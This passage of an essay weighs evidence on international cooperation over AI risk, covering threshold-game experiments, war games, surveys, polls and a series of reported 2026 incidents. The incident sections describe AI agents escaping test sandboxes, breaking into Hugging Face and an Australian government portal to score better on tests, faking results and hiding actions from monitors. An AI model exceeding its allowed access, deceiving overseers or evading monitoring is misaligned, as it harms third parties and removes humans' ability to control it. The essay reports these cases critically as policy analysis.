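The failures at 10 per cent were sensible, because averting the loss cost more than the expected loss. The failures at 90 per cent are more worrying, because everyone in those groups would have been far better off if the group had succeeded. Most members contributed a good deal, but the groups fell just short and probably lost the rest of their money as well.

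Experts' median forecasts of extinction from AI are closer to 10 per cent, the risk at which every group in the experiment failed, than to 90 per cent. However, whether it was worthwhile for students to pay depended on how the expected loss compared with the price of preventing it, and a student could lose at most twice a fair contribution. Extinction would be a much greater loss compared with what states would give up under a moratorium, so even a 5 per cent chance of it could justify a large sacrifice. Governments might not see it that way, because they can tell themselves that the true risk is close to zero, whereas the students knew the odds exactly.

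States can also talk to each other. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game, played in groups of 3, 7 and 11, in which very simple communication was enough to get groups to act. Some groups in the original experiment may therefore have failed because their members did not communicate.

### When nobody knows where disaster begins

Students in the first experiment knew exactly how much their group had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when a group does not know this. In their experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten.

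Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Each member of the group received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

In the simplest version, the group needs 150 chips. If the other nine members each buy 15, the tenth can save €15 by buying the last 15 for €6. Nobody gains by dropping out, so this is an assurance game.

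In another version, the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and a spinning wheel fixed it only after everyone had bought. Cooperation then unravels in three steps:

1. Each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to each member, and the usual €0.05 brings the benefit to €0.20. The group as a whole gains €2 from the chip, but the buyer gains only €0.20, so nobody wants to pay €1 for one.
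2. If everyone buys only cheap chips, the group cannot get past 100, and disaster is certain.
3. Since the cheap chips no longer reduce the danger, each returns only €0.05 to a buyer who paid €0.10, so a selfish player does not buy those either.

Uncertainty about the threshold turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. The group would do best to buy 200 chips, but its members have reason to buy none.

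Barrett and Dannenberg also varied the size of the loss, which in some games could be anything from €10 to €20. They ran ten games under each condition.

| What the group did not know in advance | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| The threshold and the size of the loss | 80 | 0 of 10 |

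People were less selfish than the theory predicts, since groups with an unknown threshold still bought about half the chips they needed on average. But none of the 20 groups escaped. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance, and the other four had at most a one-in-five chance.

Promises also became less reliable when students did not know the threshold. Of the students who knew it, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Groups that did not know it proposed a target of about 166 chips on average, pledged about 158 and bought fewer than 80. Students kept their word when breaking it would have hurt them, which is a reason to be cautious about any agreement on AI that relies on declarations alone. Even with a known threshold, two groups failed, each because a single member bought far fewer chips than promised.

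Later experiments found that cooperation depends on how uncertain the threshold is. In Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, groups cooperated when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and failed when it was wide, with a sharp change between the two. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that cooperation suffered most when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better if some members showed early that they were willing to pay and to share the burden fairly.

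AI resembles the least favourable of these conditions. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of a system, or can give reliable odds for each level. A government can therefore tell itself that one more step is probably safe. In the laboratory, uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not reduce cooperation. Research that shows where the danger begins might therefore help cooperation more than further argument about whether the result would be extinction or something less.

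The comparison is too pessimistic because ten students shared the benefit of every chip, whereas two states account for most frontier AI development. If only two players had split the €2 gain from an extra chip, the buyer would have received €1, the price of the chip. States can also watch each other and adjust, while these students bought all their chips at once.

In another way, the comparison is too hopeful. A student who cheated saved a few euros, but a state that secretly broke an AI moratorium might hope to dominate the world, so it could be much more tempted to cheat than the students were.

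States could agree on an artificial threshold, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a system. But crossing it would not in itself cause a disaster, so states would lack the fear that kept students cooperating. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest replacing that fear with a penalty, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out of a treaty.

These experiments support the catastrophe claim much more than the rights claim, because the same disaster harms everyone in a group, while domestic repression does not.

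### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built a game about AI in which each participant played a company racing against one other company. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338, of whom 44 per cent were South African and 11 per cent Polish.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize.

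Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, in which a winner lost everything earned in the race. The risk for a player who always chose unsafe development was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game, and half that for a player who chose it half the time.

The main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

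The rules may partly explain the first result. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose safely tie and earn 59 points each. A player who makes one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival wins by half a step. That choice adds only a ninth of the maximum risk, so the player's expected score is about 99 points if the maximum is 90 per cent and 103 if it is 60 per cent. Making a single unsafe choice is therefore almost equally rewarding in both versions, although choosing unsafely in every round is ruinous at the higher risk.

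The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people copied their rivals. If the rival had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. Someone who would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

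The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A lead did not have the same effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice.

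The researchers found both patterns in analyses they had not planned, and they warn against treating the patterns as cause and effect. Still, copying is what we would expect in an assurance game, and it suggests that early restraint could spread, as could early recklessness. In a simplified model based on the experiment, starting safely and then copying the rival was the only stable strategy when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. At the lower levels of risk, starting with an unsafe choice did better.

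A major limitation of the game as a test of the catastrophe claim is that a reckless winner harmed nobody else. It shows how people take private risks to beat a rival, but not whether they would hold back to avoid a disaster that would destroy both. Han received funding for research on this subject from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, although the failed predictions are reported openly.

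### Role-play with officials and experts

Role-play exercises are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but their situations are more realistic and their players better informed. In Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures, teams play governments and technology companies developing increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) gathers the experiences of people who ran 43 games over four years.

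The facilitators found that races between the teams made the simulated world less stable and that cooperation was hard to achieve. Teams sometimes reached international agreements but repeatedly had trouble keeping them intact. When a game ended well, the teams had almost always coordinated in some way.

These are the facilitators' reflections, and they acknowledge their own biases. The designers of such a game must also decide how dangerous it is to develop AI quickly. If the rules make a careless race likely to end in disaster, good endings will require cooperation in the game, whether or not they do in the real world. The players' difficulty cooperating is more informative, since they struggled even though the game rewarded cooperation.

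RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called Infinite Potential, in which players advise the US government during an AI crisis. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 two-hour sessions covering nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play across all players, which works out at roughly 13 players per session.

The scenario closest to the question of cooperation is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Players first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a project to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and asked the government for direct support.

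Two beliefs shaped what the players recommended. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to obstruct the Chinese project or speed up American work, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage also wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

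These beliefs correspond closely to the cost of catastrophe and the winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model. The exercise therefore gives some evidence that these are the considerations that matter to people who advise governments. It also suggests that better information could change their advice. The players wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an AGI would give its owner a durable lead.

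But the scenario required players to accept one of the most disputed premises in the debate, that China was racing to AGI. They also advised only the American government, so the exercise could show whether Americans would seek an understanding with China, but not whether China would agree to one or keep it.

Other exercises have brought in more senior people. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, report on ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior officials. The scenario was a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus that had escaped by accident. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four sessions in which players had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had 15 to 20 senior officials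 at a time play cabinet ministers in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

Unlike students, serving officials know what their governments can do. But most of these scenarios begin with a disaster under way, and governments that would help each other contain a pandemic might still refuse to slow AI development beforehand. A player in a two-hour exercise also risks nothing by recommending restraint, whereas a real minister who gave up a lead over China would have to defend the decision to voters, generals and companies.

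### What AI researchers expect

In the autumn of 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran the largest survey of expert opinion. It received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15 per cent of those it contacted. The wording of its questions affected the results. One group was asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and its median answer was 5 per cent. Another group was asked a narrower question, how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and its median answer was 10 per cent.

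This is logically odd, because the narrower event is part of the broader one and cannot be more likely. Mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong probably made the danger easier to imagine. The figures are therefore better evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than of its exact size. The response rate is another reason for caution, since people who worry about AI may have been more or less likely to answer than others.

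Survey estimates also depend on the kind of outcome asked about. Roussel and colleagues cite an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which experts gave a 31 per cent chance of a "bad or extremely bad" outcome, which covers much more than extinction. The 15 per cent risk that Roussel and colleagues assign to racing lies between these survey estimates. However, their model requires an estimate of how much riskier a race would be than careful development, and no survey asked for one.

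According to Rendall and colleagues, the combined forecast of respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half of respondents thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of that point. Rendall and colleagues add that researchers' estimates of when AGI will arrive have quickly moved earlier in recent years, so the 2047 date is probably later than many would give today.

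None of these answers shows that researchers favour an agreement between states. A researcher who estimates a 10 per cent chance of extinction might want a moratorium, or might want the most careful laboratory to build advanced AI first. AI researchers know more than most people about how the systems work, but they have no special knowledge of whether China and the United States would keep a treaty.

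### Public opinion

Polls in the United States find widespread concern about AI and considerable support for restraint. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64 per cent thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it.

Roussel and colleagues cite several other American polls:

- In 2023, 43 per cent of respondents told the polling company YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction.
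- About 60 per cent supported the six-month pause on training the most powerful systems that the Future of Life Institute had called for in March 2023.
- In May 2023, 61 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that AI posed risks to humanity.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll cannot confirm the 64 per cent figure, although Roussel and colleagues treat it as confirmation. The poll came more than two years earlier and asked about danger, not about whether to stop development.

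The wording of the 2025 question also made restraint easy to support. Few people want any technology before it is safe, and respondents did not have to weigh safety against delayed medical advances, lower growth or a Chinese lead. The question asked whether developers should build ASI, so it also could not distinguish people who want a worldwide ban from those who would accept a ban on American companies alone. This distinction matters because supporters of racing object mainly to a one-sided ban.

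British opinion looks similar. In January 2025 YouGov questioned 2,344 adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and 60 per cent favoured a ban on developing AI that is smarter than humans. Campaigners paid for both this poll and the American one, so an independent poll that mentioned the drawbacks of a ban would better test how firm the support is.

People in China appear to be much more optimistic about AI in general than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. Online samples in China include too many educated city dwellers to represent the whole population. The question was also about ordinary products, and someone who likes a translation app may still not want an AI that nobody can control.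 The gap is a reason not to assume that American fears are universal, but it is poor evidence that the Chinese public would oppose an agreement on ASI.

Judging by the study that Falcucci cites, support for a treaty could also weaken if its opponents described China as an enemy. Even a lasting majority would not decide policy. Eleven months after the Future of Life Institute's survey, Trump still rejected Amodei's call for slower development. Voters may care about AI but choose a president for other reasons, and Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections. Public support could make it easier for an American president to accept an agreement, but it does not give either government a reason to believe that the other will comply.

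## What AI incidents and developers' conduct show

The case for cooperation assumes that harm from AI crosses borders and that competition weakens precautions. For a long time, these two premises could be tested only in theory. In 2026, AI systems broke into computers belonging to companies and governments, and developers had to decide whether to slow down.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task over many steps, without a person approving each step. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents could find weaknesses in software. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were not supposed to have internet access. They found a way online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the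 road ahead* (2026).

Nobody had told the agents to attack the company. They were looking for solutions to test questions, most of which no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and the attack did not improve their scores. In their written reasoning, some agents described the intrusion as arguably unauthorised, but the attack continued.

The known harm was limited. The agents obtained some private data and the credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform, and copied private test material to a public page. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

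OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company linked its agents to the attack the next day and announced this on 21 July.

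OpenAI could have acted earlier. One of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how serious this was. They fixed what they had found, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

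The break-in fits the definition of an externality, since Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. It is a weaker example of cross-border harm, because both companies are headquartered in the United States.

### The Australian Medicare portal

A less damaging incident in June is better evidence that AI incidents can cross borders. An internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent was doing ordinary research, not a test of hacking skill, so the danger extends beyond experiments that developers already regard as risky. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

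Documents released by the Australian government, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, show how long the news took to travel:

- 19 June, Australian time: the agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- 12 August at the latest: OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public.
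- 11 September: the agency's staff find the email.
- 15 September: they confirm that the portal has a weakness.
- Nine days after the email: the news reaches the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

Australia's own systems did not detect the intrusion, and its government received no warning for 83 days. OpenAI had a record of the incident for at least 29 of those days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the intrusion public on 24 September, complained about OpenAI's delay and ordered an investigation that would also examine why his government had not noticed it.

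The agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, who called the impact "relatively minor" and described the agent's contact with other Australian sites as entirely normal. But according to the documents released two months later, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early official assurances about such incidents may be incomplete even when nobody intends to mislead.

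Australia could do little on its own to prevent this. It can secure its websites better, and its government now has more reason to pass the AI safety law it is considering for 2027, but it does not supervise the laboratory where the agent was running. The incident supports requiring developers to report quickly, because a channel between governments, such as the one the United States and China agreed to set up in September, would have helped only if OpenAI had told its own government in time.

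### A pattern across developers

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases at OpenAI's main American competitors. Anthropic announced on 30 July that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its systems had broken into three organisations. A Meta model entered another company's systems after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access. Google disclosed in September, only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had entered three companies in May.

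METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

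These totals do not measure cross-border harm. Anthropic did not name the organisations its systems entered, and a count of 100 notifications does not show how many went abroad or how much damage each involved. In another case, the research laboratory Transluce examined attempts by someone's agents to break into a Canadian government website, but would not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. A government cannot know which state to complain to unless investigators can tell whose agent is responsible.

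### Hackers with AI tools

Criminals and spies had also begun to use AI to cause harm deliberately, and that harm crossed borders. In July 2026 a Chinese engineer published ARTEX, a free tool originally meant for defence, which uses a language model to test computer systems for weaknesses. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August, in some cases stealing the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) describes the warning, in which the FBI added that the tool could let people with little expertise attack many organisations at once.

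Officials believe ARTEX may also have played a part in a break-in at the CIA and at least two other American intelligence agencies, according to New York Times reporting summarised in WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026). The attackers' identity remains unclear. The breached system held only unclassified material, but its search records could reveal what American analysts were interested in.

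Days later Canada announced that hackers who appeared to be using AI had breached government networks, including a system for export controls. BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* (2026), which reported the announcement, also cites a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Many of them had seen breaches rise by 30 to 100 per cent in a year. The survey cannot isolate the effect of AI because attacks may have risen for other reasons, and some of the firms have a commercial interest in the findings because they sell help after an attack.

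Hackers crossed borders long before AI, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that many of the techniques are well known. AI mainly makes attacks faster and reduces the skill they require. The catastrophe claim's premise that harm crosses borders is therefore sound for cyberattacks, but it would have been sound without these incidents. The agent cases show a newer problem, that a developer can cause harm in another country without intending to or even knowing that it has.

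### How close this came to loss of control

The agents at Hugging Face acted against human wishes, but OpenAI could still shut down the test runs once it understood what was happening, so this was not yet loss of control.

The delay still matters because an overseer can stop only what it has noticed, and Hugging Face noticed the incident before OpenAI did. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and admitted that its agents could get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security alone to solve this.

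The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February, before these incidents. It concluded that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes dangerous abilities harder to find in advance.

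The summer's events are consistent with that assessment. The agents were capable enough to break into a company and continue the attack for days, but they were trying to pass a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were trying to escape human control permanently. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and they do not show how likely one is, because a system that can enter a poorly defended portal may be very far from one that could defeat every attempt to stop it. But the incidents are a reason to doubt that a developer will always know when its systems have gone wrong.

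### Anthropic's conditional promise

The known facts do not establish that competition caused the missed warnings at OpenAI. Information failed to reach the people in charge, which can happen in a company with no rivals. The best evidence about competition comes from a company that explained its reasoning.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the earlier versions, first published in 2023, the company committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic abandoned that approach in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It called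 this a collective action problem.

The new policy still contains promises about highly capable models, but they depend on what competitors do:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead |
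| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To delay until it matches or exceeds them |
| One competitor adopts a better precaution that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The promise to delay does not apply in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation the catastrophe claim is about. The policy resembles a strategy for an assurance game, since Anthropic promises to be careful if its competitors are. It also depends on evidence about their safety measures, just as a treaty between states would depend on verification.

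OpenAI has a clause similar to Anthropic's. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI admitted the change publicly and judged that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Such clauses make sense for each company, but they mean that one reckless developer could release the others from their commitments.

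Anthropic also had reasons besides competition for the change. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because this would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. The old promise was also less firm than many people believed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone who had pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The author accepts that the company was responsible for giving a different impression.

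Anthropic acknowledged in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Competition therefore led the company to weaken a promise before anyone could observe any effect on its precautions. This still matters because a promise is valuable partly for letting others rely on it, but it does not prove that Anthropic's models became less safe that month.

The company came close to the catastrophe claim when it recommended that independent bodies judge the safety of every leading developer's systems, and that countries harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also says that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management. Neither this general judgement nor Anthropic's explanation shows how strong the pressure is.

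### Pauses in a competitive industry

If competition always defeated caution, no leading developer would stop work on its own. Several did in 2026.

OpenAI acted first. In August it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research, and its expanded monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. These effects support the premise that safety measures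 slow developers down and cost them money.

The August measures were not enough. In September a research model exploited a mistake in OpenAI's settings to reach the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it used teams of agents to attack its own defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. It also halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

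The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported in October that an earlier review had found ways for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to the Straits Times, OpenAI claimed to have fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic took its largest step on 30 November. It paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It would use the time to move technical staff to safety and security work. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers could use a newly trained model to help build later ones. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular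 danger.

OpenAI's pauses followed embarrassing failures, so they may show only that a company stops when continuing looks more damaging to it than stopping. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way, although its systems had broken into other organisations earlier in the year. Its February policy required it to wait only if it had a clear lead or its rivals were at least as careful. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records an April revision that made explicit that the company might consider pausing in other circumstances too. Written commitments can therefore be a poor guide to conduct, since a company may do more than it committed to as well as less.

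*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share price rose on news of the pause, only 11 days after the company had sold shares to the public. This counts against the idea that markets always penalise restraint. But a one-day rise is little evidence of how shareholders would react to a year-long delay, and Anthropic could still sell the models it had already released.

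The pauses were also short. Six weeks is between 6 and 12 per cent of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped in September to gain for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", but believes that a careful company can start a race to the top, in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He reports that rivals become more interested in a practice when recruits tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is his own account of his company.

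In the same essay he asks for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Such laws would be much less necessary if setting an example were enough. The year's conduct best fits a moderate version of the premise. Competition did not prevent developers from taking expensive precautions, but it limited what they would promise and probably how long they would wait. Nobody can observe how long they would have paused without rivals.

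These companies are all American, can hire one another's staff and are subject to the same courts. States have fewer such ties. For example, a government that slowed its own military AI would not attract Chinese engineers by its caution. Evidence of restraint between companies therefore applies only partly to the major AI powers.

### Whether one state can contain a capability

Open models make it difficult for a state to contain a dangerous capability by controlling its own developers. Anyone can download and run an open model, often without the original safeguards. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that developers cannot recall such a model after releasing it.

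In October 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the best models overall by an average of about three months. If that gap still held, a state that made its companies withhold a new capability would have about three months before others could download something similar. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up half that time. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI expected many other developers' models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

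The estimate is an average based on general performance, so a particular dangerous skill might spread faster or more slowly. It also compares only models that developers have released. OpenAI kept the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack for internal research, and the gap between such models and open ones may be wider than the public record suggests. The gap might also change if the leading developers stopped. Their followers learn partly from the leaders' models, so restraint by the leaders could slow everyone down somewhat.

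Hospitals, banks and governments could use even a few months to repair weaknesses before attackers had the same tools. But attackers were using ARTEX within about a month of its release, and the FBI issued its public warning about three months after that. One state's restraint can therefore give defenders time, but it is unlikely to contain a capability for long unless the states that host the other developers, including the Chinese companies behind many leading open models, accept similar limits.

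## Whether rivalry produces AI that violates rights

The agent break-ins of 2026 bear mainly on the catastrophe claim, so the rights claim needs different evidence. Few people dispute that governments use AI to abuse people. The open question is whether they do it more because the major AI powers are rivals. Rivalry could increase such abuse in three ways. Governments might weaken legal protections so that their companies can keep up. Armed forces and security agencies might adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected as too dangerous or intrusive. Without common rules, companies in one country might sell repressive tools that companies elsewhere refuse to sell.

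### Weaker legal safeguards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats some AI systems as high-risk, including many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum. Companies that supply them must assess the risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make sure a person can overrule the system. Many public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it moved the date by a year, to August 2028.

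When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, its stated reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late and some member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce costs and make European companies more competitive. This had been a priority since 2024, when a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

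The practical reason would have applied even if Europe had no foreign competitors. The economic reason is closer to the rights claim, but it concerns trade more than rivalry between states. It is also weaker than it looks, because the Act covers every company that sells in the EU, so an American supplier of hiring software has the same duties there as a German one. The rules burden European companies more mainly because those companies make more of their sales in the EU, and an agreement on ASI between the United States and China would not change that.

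The delay removed some legal protection but did not make abuse legal. A job applicant rejected by a biased system in early 2027 cannot rely on the postponed duties but can still use European laws on discrimination and data protection. The Act's bans, such as the one on building face databases from pictures scraped off the internet, had applied since February 2025 and remained in force. It is too early to know whether the delay will increase violations.

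The American government has cited foreign rivalry more directly. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws on AI, arguing that the country was in a race with its adversaries and that conflicting state rules would hold its companies back. The order criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, or unfair treatment by automated systems. Rivalry was therefore a stated reason for attacking a rights protection, but it may not have been the real one. The administration also objected to the content of the Colorado law, and technology companies wanted lighter regulation regardless of what China did.

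### Autonomous targeting in current wars

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. A drone that can recognise and follow a target by itself can continue after it loses the signal, so better jamming gives the other side a reason to automate more of the task. This is a clear example of competition reducing human control. The reported deaths of three Ukrainians, which horrified Türk, may be one result. That depends largely on whether the operator or the drone chose the target, and investigators may be unable to tell from the wreckage.

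In Gaza, the Israeli military used AI to recommend targets. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that officers sometimes approved a strike after only about 20 seconds, knowing that the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. If both figures are right, Lavender marked up to about 3,700 people by mistake. The military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

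Supporters of AI targeting systems argue that greater accuracy could spare civilians. This is possible, but the number of civilians killed also depends on how many attacks an army makes. If a system halves the error rate but an army uses it to make four times as many attacks, the number of mistaken attacks doubles.

Neither war is a contest to build ASI. Ukraine and Israel wanted these tools to fight enemies they already had, and would have wanted them even if the United States and China had been on good terms. An agreement between the United States and China might still help if it limited what they supplied to others, or if other states adopted the same limits. The wars are good evidence that fighting leads armies to rely on machines with less checking, but they do not show how much the rivalry between the major AI powers adds to this.

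### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special usage policy. In September 2025 it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

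The department maintained that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that a private supplier should not dictate how. One democratic argument for this is that voters can remove a government but not the management of a company. But the law permits a wide range of uses. The department's policy requires "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. American agencies can also buy personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people.

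Anthropic's own limits also fell short of human rights standards in one respect, because they protected only Americans from mass surveillance and the right to privacy belongs to everyone.

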